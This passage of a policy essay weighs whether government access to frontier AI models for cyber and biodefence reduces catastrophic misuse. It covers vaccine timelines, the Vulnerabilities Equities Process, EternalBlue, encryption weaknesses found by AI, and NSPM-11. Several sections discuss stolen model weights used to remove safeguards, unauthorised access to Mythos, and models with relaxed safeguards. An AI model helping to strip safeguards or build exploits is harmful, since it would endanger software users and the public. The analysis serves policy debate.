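| Large trial and US authorisation | 27 July – 18 December | 144 | Recruitment and review, but not the wait for infections |
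| From authorisation until every American adult was eligible for a vaccine | 18 December – 19 April 2021 | 122 | Planning deliveries, but not making doses |

Moderna's vaccine was authorised after 342 days, of which design took two. If AI had designed it instantly, authorisation would have come on 16 December instead of 18 December. Even if AI had halved the time taken by every step before the large trial, authorisation would have taken 243 days, more than twice the target.

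The large trial alone took longer than 100 days, and some of that time was unavoidable. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only infections that began at least 14 days after the second dose. A trial like this can't count its first case for 42 days, even if every volunteer joins on the first day. Researchers then have to wait until enough volunteers have caught the disease to show whether the vaccine works.

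The mission therefore depends on doing much of the work before an outbreak. CEPI wants researchers to develop prototype vaccines in advance and manufacturers to keep factories ready between crises. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would also require major hospitals to maintain permanent teams and contracts for clinical trials. Regulators might then accept a smaller trial for a vaccine that closely resembles one they already know, as they do when manufacturers update the flu vaccine each year.

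AI could save much more time on a less familiar pathogen. Moderna designed its vaccine in only two days because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and developing mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of the virus. Researchers have been looking for an HIV vaccine for about 40 years. When nobody knows what a good vaccine would look like, design is the slowest step, and a better model could save years. Governments would benefit most from using AI on neglected families of viruses now, before an attack.

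Better design could also relieve a manufacturing bottleneck for antibody drugs. These drugs protect people soon after an injection, without waiting for the immune system to respond, but manufacturers have to grow them in cells. Red Queen Bio, a start-up backed by OpenAI, uses AI to design antibodies against influenza, tests them in the laboratory and feeds the results back into its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI*). Its chief executive, Nikolai Eroshenko, argues that an antibody that binds more tightly works at a lower dose. If AI reduced the dose to a tenth, the same factory could supply ten times as many people. The company plans its first clinical trials for 2027, so nobody yet knows whether its antibodies protect people.

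Vaccine doses also have to reach people. Operation Warp Speed delivered Covid-19 vaccines with the help of military contracts and logistics. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn that the armed forces may be busy elsewhere in the next crisis. They want a permanent civilian system with regional warehouses, contracts signed in advance, and data on where doses have gone. Existing software could do much of the tracking if states agreed to share the data.

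### Why a vaccine is harder to deliver than a patch

Copying a software patch costs almost nothing, but a vaccine manufacturer needs raw materials, sterile equipment and trained staff for every batch. A software company can also often withdraw a faulty patch and restore the old version. Because nobody can remove a vaccine from a person's body, regulators have good reason to demand more evidence about vaccines than software companies need for patches, and better AI would not change that.

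Vaccines have one advantage over software patches, which is that a vaccine that reduces transmission also protects people who haven't been vaccinated, while a patch mainly protects the computer that has it. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, vaccination has to prevent more than two-thirds of those infections for the outbreak to shrink. With a vaccine that reduces transmission by 90%, about 74% of people have to accept it. If only 60% do, the vaccine would slow the outbreak but not stop it.

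### Does biology favour the attacker?

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that biology favours the attacker. A pathogen copies itself and spreads without further help, while defence is expensive, involves many organisations and usually begins after the attack. Olivia Scharfman, a biotechnology fellow at the Institute for Progress, argues that attackers can take as long as they want to develop a weapon, but defenders don't have years to design a countermeasure. A vaccine for one pathogen may also do nothing against the next.

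This argument is strong if defence means only vaccines and drugs, but weaker if it includes measures that work against many pathogens. Ventilation, air filters and well-fitted respirators (masks that filter the air the wearer breathes) can remove airborne particles before anyone has identified the virus, sequenced its genome or run a clinical trial.

These measures can be valuable even if they only slow an outbreak. Suppose again that each infected person infects three others, and that each round of infection takes five days. After 100 days, or 20 rounds, one case would in theory lead to about 3.5 billion new infections in the latest round, although the virus would run short of people to infect before then. If cleaner air and respirators halved transmission, that round would include about 3,300 new infections. A vaccine that arrived on day 100 would be far more useful if transmission had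 been halved.

Halving transmission across a country would be very hard, and it is uncertain how much clean indoor air could contribute. People also catch diseases at home, outdoors, by touch and from insects. Respirators work only if people have and wear them, and fitting better ventilation in every school and hospital would take years.

Good respirators and clean-air technology already exist, though OpenAI may be right that AI could speed up the development of better ones. A government could buy respirators for its hospital staff and power-station workers this year without using a frontier model. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat protective equipment mainly as an industrial problem, and want governments to support reusable equipment and factories at home and in allied countries.

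### Finding out where an outbreak came from

Attribution is the search for an outbreak's origin. Investigators need early samples, a record of how the disease spread, and data from laboratories or nature to compare with the pathogen. The origin affects what a government does next. It would look for infected animals after a natural outbreak, inspect the laboratory after an accident, and search for the people responsible after an attack.

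AI can help identify which laboratory engineered a piece of DNA, because laboratories tend to prefer certain genetic parts and ways of joining them, and a model can learn these patterns. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9% of engineered plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. PlasmidGPT, published in 2026, was trained on more than 153,000 engineered plasmids. These are specialised models, so the results are weak evidence of what a frontier model would add.

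An 82% success rate would give investigators a useful lead, but it is far too low to justify a prosecution or a military response. It applies only to laboratories in the training data. If half of the plausible suspects were missing from the data and all suspects were equally likely to be responsible, the success rate would fall to about 41%. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that most laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens are missing, and that covering them would take 10 to 100 times as much data. Governments are better placed than companies to collect this data because much of it would have to stay secret.

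Past investigations were slow for other reasons. The Soviet Union hid for more than a decade that the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk came from a weapons plant. The FBI took until 2008 to name a suspect in the 2001 American anthrax letters. That anthrax had not been genetically engineered, so a search for signs of engineering would not have identified the sender. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed, partly because investigators could not get early data and samples from China, and a frontier model can't analyse samples that a government refuses to share.

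The American government funded a research programme, FELIX, that developed tools for detecting engineered DNA, but it has not turned them into a permanent service. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list five capabilities that attribution requires. They judge that two don't exist, one is at an early research stage, and one exists only in fragments. They describe the fifth, cooperation with other countries, as "rapidly degrading" after the United States left the World Health Organization and withdrew health staff from abroad. The United Nations can also investigate alleged biological attacks, but it has never used its procedure to do so.

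Better attribution might prevent some attacks, because a government that expects to be identified has more reason to fear retaliation. It would be less likely to deter a terrorist who wants credit or expects to die. An attacker might also try to frame someone else, which is another reason to treat an AI model's answer as one piece of evidence alongside intelligence reports and interviews.

### What the government is paying for

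In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its plan for American biodefence. It called for investment in AI for disease surveillance, countermeasure research, attribution, tracing AI-designed sequences, testing models and screening DNA orders. It did not give a cost for any of these.

In 2024 Congress provided about $1 billion for BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop countermeasures, $825 million for Project BioShield, which buys them, and $980 million for the national stockpile. The total was about $2.8 billion. OpenAI's offer of free access is useful to a small research team, but using a model costs very little compared with trials, factories and stockpiles.

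Several recent decisions have gone against the Commission's advice. In 2025 the health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion linked to grants for disease monitoring, laboratory testing and outbreak control. The money was mostly left over from the Covid-19 emergency, so this wasn't an annual cut of that size. A court has ordered the department to restore the grants in 23 states and Washington, DC, while a lawsuit continues. Still, health departments reported losing staff who respond to outbreaks. In 2026, however, the State Department committed $50 million to CEPI for countermeasures against Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola.

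In August 2025 the health department also began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days because it already had an mRNA method it could adapt to a new virus. Losing that kind of preparation could easily add more time to vaccine development in the next pandemic than a better design model would save.

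## Does the same access also make attacks more likely?

A government that uses a frontier model badly may only waste money, for instance by finding flaws that nobody fixes. It could also do harm by keeping quiet about a flaw it should have reported, provoking a rival into building the same tools, or losing control of the model or its findings. Even modest dangers of this kind matter. In the earlier invented example, access cut each attack's chance of success by a quarter, but it did net harm if the number of attempts rose by more than a third.

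### Keeping a flaw secret

The networks the NSA protects often run the same software as the foreign networks it breaks into. If the agency finds a flaw in Windows, it can tell Microsoft, whose patch will also protect the NSA's targets. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy, which leaves American hospitals exposed too. Defense One notes that agencies already stockpile exploits.

The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Officials created it in secret in 2008 and 2009. They published a full charter only in November 2017, after critics alleged that attackers had used flaws the government had withheld, as Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* explains. The charter, the US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless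 there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. A decision takes up to six steps:

1. An agency finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It sends the process's secretariat a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it.
2. The secretariat, which the NSA runs, tells the other agencies within one working day. Any agency with a stake has five working days to agree or object.
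3. If agencies disagree, their experts have seven working days to look for a compromise.
4. If they find none, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. It normally meets once a month. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the CIA, Homeland Security, the Treasury and the Commerce Department.
5. An agency that loses can take its case to the National Security Council.
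6. If the answer is disclosure, the government tries to inform the software's maker within seven working days. If the answer is secrecy, the board looks at the flaw again every year.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement and military operations. It also considers how the government's relations with companies and other countries would suffer if the secret came out. The charter gives these criteria no weights, so two boards could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

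The government publishes very little about the results. Congress requires an annual count of the flaws disclosed. The count for 2023 was 39, including ten that the government had kept secret in earlier years. The number it still holds is classified. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but a percentage can't show how dangerous the others were.

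### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it with other NSA tools. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly because the NSA had learned of the theft and warned the company.

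On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began using the EternalBlue exploit to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of 236 National Health Service trusts and led hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide and caused about $10 billion in damage. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, counts both among the most damaging cyberattacks of the past decade.

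The NSA was only partly to blame for WannaCry's damage. The attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and the hospitals it hit had not installed the patch or were running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, attackers could still have studied the patch and built an exploit, but they would have had to do the work themselves. Owners would also have had five years instead of two months to fix their computers, and most vulnerable ones would have been updated or thrown away by 2017.

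### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the charter, had run the NSA's hacking unit. He argued that the government needs some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). Agencies often learn attackers' plans by breaking into the attackers' computers. An agency that reported every flaw would lose many of those sources, while its foreign rivals kept theirs.

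Defenders of secrecy can also point out that most attackers get in with stolen passwords or flaws that already have patches, so disclosing a few more flaws would protect few people. The NSA has long held that some flaws are safe to keep secret because "nobody but us" has the skill or computing power to exploit them.

AI undermines that last argument. At the lower of the two older estimates of rediscovery, 5.7% a year, someone else has about a 25% chance of finding a given flaw within five years. If similar models raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 50%, that chance would be 97%. An agency can't assume that a flaw its model found will stay hidden from an attacker with a downloaded model of similar skill.

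The process was also designed for a small number of flaws. IAPS dates the first previously unknown vulnerability found by an AI model to 2024, and says reported finds stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 alone found more than 500. By the autumn, Anthropic's models were finding about 91 candidate flaws a day in open-source code alone. If an agency found a tenth as many and all of them reached the board, the board would have about 270 to consider at its monthly meeting, or less than a minute for each if the meeting lasted four hours.

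A backlog would keep software flaws secret even if nobody intended it. The charter's preference for disclosure takes effect only when somebody makes a decision, and nobody tells the software's maker about the flaw before then.

On the other hand, AI gives agencies less reason to hoard flaws. EternalBlue was worth keeping for years because it was hard to replace. A team that can find a new flaw in days loses much less by reporting an old one, and it can still use the old one against targets that are slow to patch. A better rule for flaws found by AI would be to disclose each one automatically unless an agency applies within a few days to keep it, with a cap on how many an agency may hold. The exceptions would be few enough for the board to examine properly.

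Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, told Defense One to expect "a real equity conversation" about such flaws. She said that if Americans exploit something in an adversary's network, they also have to defend against it at home. The outcome will affect how willing companies are to cooperate. A software maker may hesitate to send unpatched flaws to Gold Eagle's central store if it suspects the Pentagon, which supports the programme, will pass them to its hackers.

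### Searching foreign networks for weaknesses

The NSA has been using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Defense One relays this from a *New York Times* report citing current and former officials. The officials described an evaluation of the model's abilities, which isn't evidence that the NSA has broken into anything with it, though the agency probably has a practical use in mind.

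This work could reduce attacks in several ways. An agency with access to an attacker's network can find out who the next target is and warn them. It can also disrupt the attack. In November 2018, US Cyber Command reportedly cut off the internet connection of a Russian propaganda operation around the American midterm elections. A government that expects retaliation may also decide not to attack.

The 2018 operation interrupted its target for only a few days, so disruption mostly just delays attackers. Deterrence is harder to judge, because an attack that a government decided against leaves no trace. The threat of retaliation also does little to deter terrorists. A state considering an attack on the American power grid already risks sanctions and military retaliation, and better American hacking tools probably add only a little to that deterrent.

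Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that China and Russia will fear frontier-model attacks by the United States, its allies or criminals, while their own companies lack early access to the models for defence. It predicts that this fear will push Chinese AI companies to catch up by any means available, including distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), but will also give China a reason to negotiate over AI security.

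One agency's access is likely to have only a small marginal effect on the race with rivals, as it does on deterrence. Chinese companies already had strong commercial reasons to catch up, and Chinese officials would probably assume that the NSA had the model even if it didn't.

Two other dangers depend more directly on what the NSA does. An intruder who is only spying on a power grid's computers looks much like one who is preparing to switch them off, so in a crisis a government that discovers the intrusion might strike first. Using an exploit can also let the target copy it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an NSA attack. If AI lets an agency carry out many more operations, its targets will have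 more chances to copy its tools.

### Stolen access, stolen models and stolen findings

By mid-May 2026, at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, Just Security reports. Government use did not cause this breach, but agencies also rely on contractors. When Mythos was announced, Hayden Smith, co-founder of the software security company Hunted Labs, told Defense One that the model falling into the wrong hands was "barely a hypothetical", even with careful vetting.

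A thief could steal a login, the model's weights, or the model's findings. A thief with a login can use the model until the company notices and closes the account. A thief with the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can run a private copy indefinitely and remove its safeguards. The findings could include a list of unpatched flaws or working exploits.

As more people get access, it becomes more likely that someone will lose or sell their login. Suppose each authorised user has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so per year. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 0.5% with 50 users and about 63% with 10,000. The company can limit the damage by watching for strange behaviour, but it may see little of the activity on a classified network.

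Governments have some advantages over companies in protecting weights. They vet their staff, can imprison leakers, and can keep the weights on classified networks, away from the internet. AI companies employ people from all over the world and sell access to the public. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work on encryption, and the companies are responsible for their own security.

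But American intelligence agencies have a poor record of protecting this kind of material. Besides the NSA's loss of EternalBlue, a CIA software engineer, Joshua Schulte, stole much of the agency's hacking arsenal in 2016 and gave it to WikiLeaks, which began publishing documents about it in March 2017. Background checks and keeping the network off the internet did not stop him. The CIA's review found that the hacking unit had prioritised building tools over securing them, and that the agency might never have noticed the theft if the thief had sold the material to a foreign state and nobody had published it.

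The company stores the model's weights on its own computers whether or not a government uses the model, so putting a copy in a government data centre adds a second place from which they could be stolen. An agency can avoid this by using the model through the company's service, but the company may then see the agency's secrets.

An agency's list of unpatched flaws may be more dangerous to lose than the model that found them, because a flaw can stay useful for much longer, as EternalBlue did. If downloadable models catch up in about six months, stolen weights put a thief only about six months ahead of other attackers, though the thief could do great harm in that time. The agency can shrink its list by reporting more of the flaws.

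### Biodefence research that helps attackers

People who defend against pathogens often have to learn what an attacker would want to know. To find out whether a vaccine will keep working, researchers need to predict which changes would let a virus escape it. To improve DNA screening, they need to know which dangerous orders it would miss. Frontier models could produce more of these answers, and faster, and a government team may have a version with fewer biological safeguards.

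Dangerous knowledge can escape through publication, theft or an insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker gained both his expertise and his anthrax inside a programme meant to protect Americans.

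Secret research may also alarm other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but permits protective work, and it has no inspectors to check which of the two a country is doing. A state that learns of a rival's secret project to predict dangerous mutations might conclude that the rival is building a weapon, and start a similar project itself.

Publishing a software flaw after it has been fixed is usually sensible, because the flaw becomes mostly harmless once users install the patch. But a published recipe for a worse virus would remain dangerous for as long as people were susceptible to it, and nobody can make people immune to everything a model might help design.

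The risk varies widely between projects. An attacker would learn little from work on sorting sequencing flags, designing antibodies against known influenza strains or improving respirators. OpenAI's terms for government teams already exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which removes some of the worst cases. Such terms work only if someone recognises that a project is dangerous before the model answers, and a project can become dangerous halfway through. Reviewers should therefore check results as well as proposals. There seems to be no public case of AI-assisted biodefence research leaking to an attacker, but the field is young and governments would have reason to hide a leak.

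### The encryption weaknesses of late 2026

Encryption is the clearest recent test of whether officials and companies will warn the public about what AI finds. It protects bank transfers, medical records and military messages using mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Two old methods, RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, still protect much of the internet. Because a large quantum computer could break both, governments were already replacing them with "post-quantum" methods.

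At first, AI companies published their results openly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and to find a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was still choosing its new methods and could discard the weak ones.

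The later results were more serious. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption already in use. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites anonymous sources who say that the companies told the government, and that Anthropic paused its research in October and Google in November at the NSA's request. The sources say that OpenAI paused too, but VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied.

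On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. The NSA's advisory didn't identify the weaknesses. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat.

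Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) followed on 5 December with a joint statement that does not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop the models from helping develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

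The companies found the weaknesses themselves, so government access didn't create this danger, but it did give the findings to the country's main code-breaking agency, which could use them to read other people's messages. Geo News reports that the NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant code-breaking result from AI research. The agency would then face the Windows dilemma again with far more at stake, and it is unclear whether the VEP would apply.

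So far the agency's conduct is mildly reassuring. VandeHei reports that it issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. The warning also encouraged foreign targets to adopt encryption that the agency may be unable to break. But the agency could still benefit from the old messages it has stored and from everyone who is slow to switch.

Keeping the method secret is also easier to justify here than for ordinary software flaws. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, whereas switching to a different kind of encryption reveals almost nothing about how to break the old kind. Defenders can act on the warning without the details. The details would help them decide which systems to replace first, but would help attackers more.

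Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports coordinating with security agencies and disclosing dangerous results carefully, but opposes slowing discovery. She argues that people can trust an encryption method only after many experts have tried to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. She won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her article appeared the day before the joint statement, which cites it approvingly.

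The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicted that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and thinks the government is right to decide who sees what and when.

A short pause could be justified if it gave the companies time to secure the findings against theft, but it becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts. One of Reuters' sources says Anthropic has lost nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working on encryption throughout, the pause could have cut the American lead in code-breaking by about two-thirds, but not the lead in general ability, because the American companies kept improving their models.

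The NSA's other proposals would last longer than a pause. One would require people in the AI industry to hold American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, which would shut out many of the AI companies' foreign experts. Some cryptographers from other countries could lose the right to read their own results. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements or who would enforce them. If the proposals took effect, fewer independent experts would be able to test the new encryption methods that the NSA is telling everyone to adopt.

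## Do these defences need broad national-security deployment, or only narrow access?

Many of the dangers of government access grow with the number of users and operations. The benefits measured so far come from defensive work, such as repairing software. They might justify deploying models across national security, or only much narrower access.

It helps to separate three levels:

1. Narrow civilian access: named teams outside the military and intelligence agencies use a model for named protective tasks, on data that isn't secret. CISA's team that scans government software with Mythos Preview is an example.
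2. Classified access for defence only: named teams with security clearance use a model on secret networks or data, but still only for protective tasks. The NSA red teams that tested the agency's own networks had this kind of access.
3. Broad deployment: military and intelligence staff in general can use models for any mission, including spying, choosing targets for air strikes and breaking into foreign networks.

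### What each defence needs

The table applies these levels to the main defensive functions. The last column is a judgment based on the evidence so far.

| Function | Who does it | Needs secret data? | Needs a model with fewer safeguards? | Lowest level that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning public code | Software companies, maintainers, AI developers, CISA | No | Sometimes, to prove a flaw is real by building an exploit | Narrow civilian, though companies can do most of it without the government |
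| Repairing government-written software | The agency that owns the code, and its contractors | Only if the code is secret | Sometimes, for the same reason | Narrow civilian; classified for secret code |
| Testing classified networks | NSA and military red teams | Yes | Yes, because the model has to break in | Classified, for defence only |
| Threat intelligence | Security companies, AI developers, CISA, intelligence agencies | Yes for intercepted messages, no for most malware and logs | Occasionally, if the model refuses to examine an attack | Narrow civilian; classified for intercepted messages |
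| Reading sequencing data | Public health agencies and groups such as SecureBio | Rarely, for example at military bases | Not so far | Narrow civilian; classified for military data |
| Designing countermeasures | Drug companies, universities, national laboratories | Rarely | Often, because some standard models block professional biology | Narrow civilian |

No function in the table needs broad deployment. This is partly true by definition, since a team can always do a protective task without permission to do anything else. But the functions also need different kinds of access. A vaccine laboratory may need a model with fewer biological safeguards, but it doesn't need access to secrets. A team that translates intercepted messages does need that access, though an ordinary model is probably enough. No function in the table needs both cyber and biological safeguards relaxed, so an agency could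 ask for one change at a time.

Threat intelligence is the hardest defence to fit within defence-only access. Agencies collect intercepted messages by spying, sometimes by breaking into foreign computers. Using a model to read messages an agency already has, in order to warn a hospital, is clearly protective. Using the model to break into an attacker's server to find out which hospital is next also has a protective purpose, but it is an attack, so a defence-only rule would forbid using the model for it. A government could approve such operations separately for one team, which would go beyond defence-only access without giving the model to everyone else.

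### What NSPM-11 orders

American policy aims for broad deployment. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. Where possible, they must share the AI tools they adapt or build, so that each tool can support several missions. A tool that one team builds to test American networks could therefore reach a team that breaks into foreign ones.

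NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change a system that staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help defenders, because a supplier could not switch off their tools during a dispute. But the ability to cut off a user is also a safeguard, because it lets a company stop a thief with a stolen login. An agency can preserve both protections by agreeing in advance that the company can suspend a suspicious account but not the whole system.

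Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. An agency can grant a waiver of up to a year if it needs the company for national security. Possible grounds include operational imperatives, testing, threat-intelligence sharing and other mission-critical uses. The head of the agency must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

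The memorandum does forbid some uses, including censorship and unlawful surveillance, and it holds commanders and agency heads responsible for following the rules. EPIC, an American privacy group, dismisses the memorandum's treatment of civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the memorandum continues more of President Biden's policy than the administration admits, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*). The public can't fully judge the rules because the memorandum also called for a classified annex.

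The administration argues for broad deployment mostly on military grounds. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), AI can protect troops, make operations more precise and keep the United States ahead of its adversaries. The Pentagon had already agreed with eight AI companies in May to put their technology on classified networks. Military advantage may be a good reason for broad deployment, but it is a different benefit from making catastrophic misuse less likely.

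### Can an agency separate one use from another?

NSPM-11's waivers suggest that the government thinks a defensive relationship with an AI company can, at least sometimes, continue without a military one. If an agency ended a company's contract because the company refused to support autonomous weapons, the agency could still exchange threat intelligence with that company under a waiver.

The waivers are fairly weak evidence, though. Sharing threat intelligence might only mean that a company warns the agency about hackers who misuse its models, which doesn't require the agency to use a model. "Operational imperatives" could also include attacks. The waivers therefore depend on whether the government needs a supplier, and only incidentally on whether the work is defensive or offensive.

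The waivers would also be an unreliable basis for long-term defensive work. A team that spent four months connecting a model to its systems would have at most eight months to use it before the waiver ended. The memorandum has no rule on whether an agency can renew a waiver.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a better test because some work continued during it. Axios reported that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic excluded mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After talks failed, the Pentagon ordered its units to remove the company's products within 180 days. According to CBS News, the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

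Even that order allowed exceptions. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) describes exemptions for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative", if the unit had a plan to reduce the risks. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo that extended the deadline to 29 September and no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable risk.

The NSA used Mythos under what Defense One calls "carveouts". CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* cites an anonymous source who told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic had sent engineers to train the agency's staff. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Anthropic and the agency were also finalising a contract that barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the phrase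 "any lawful use". The White House reportedly wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies.

This was partly because intelligence agencies did not have enough of the newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos could run on older ones. The NSA may have accepted Anthropic's limits because it had no good substitute, and it might bargain harder once it has more chips.

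The episode shows that cyber defence can continue under a supplier's restrictions. A ban on autonomous weapons doesn't stop a red team from testing a network. But the episode doesn't show that the NSA could work under a defence-only rule, because the agency was also evaluating how well Mythos found weaknesses in foreign networks. Anthropic's terms forbade only a short list of uses, whereas narrow defensive access permits only a short list.

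The NSA's red teams are a closer match, since they were authorised to use Mythos through Project Glasswing, which was for defensive work. They could evidently do useful testing within that limit, but there is no public account of how carefully anyone checked that they kept to it.

The courts have not settled how much a government may pressure a supplier that sets limits. In August, a judge in San Francisco called the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Morse thinks the full court will probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed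 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Even the August ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

### The case for broad deployment

Attackers and defenders in government often have the same skills and are sometimes the same people. In 2016, when the NSA was preparing to merge its offensive and defensive sides, its offensive staff outnumbered its 3,000 defenders by eight to one, according to Fortune (2016). If only the defenders had been allowed to use a frontier model, eight in nine of these people would have gone without it. When the NSA set up a Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019, it drew some of the staff from the group that breaks into foreign networks. General Rudd now leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, whose work includes offensive operations (SecurityWeek).

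An agency can still limit access by task instead of by person. Many police forces let officers search certain databases only for a named investigation, and the NSA could similarly let a specialist use a model to test American networks but not foreign ones. But a tester who learns a new technique from the model while defending a network can later use it in an attack without the model.

Working closely with offensive operations may also matter less for defence than officials suggest. An NSA official told The Record that "a good defense is a strong offense", but his example was a centre that helps 1,900 private organisations protect their own networks, which doesn't require offensive operations.

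A more practical argument is that nobody can list every defensive need in advance. The encryption weaknesses of late 2026 turned up while companies were testing new models, and few officials would have put them on a list of approved tasks in January. During a break-in, an analyst might need to translate the attackers' messages, take apart their malware and understand a power station's controls in one night. If each task needed a new approval, the attackers would gain hours.

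A government that limits access can approve purposes instead of exact tasks, and let a duty officer grant emergency permission that someone reviews the next day. Supporters of broad deployment can fairly object that a purpose such as "protect American networks" could cover almost anything, including hacking a suspected attacker. The approval would therefore also have to exclude certain acts, starting with breaking into systems whose owners have not agreed to a test.

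Procurement is slow, and so is replacing a supplier. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* warns that replacing Anthropic may not be simple. If every defensive team had to negotiate its own contract, many would get the model after their head start had ended.

This is a strong argument for buying broadly, but an agency doesn't have to use everything it buys. One contract could give dozens of agencies the option of using a model, and each could switch it on for particular teams. The need for training is probably a reason to start small, because if the NSA needs Anthropic engineers to teach its specialists, the company can't do the same for a million soldiers and analysts at once.

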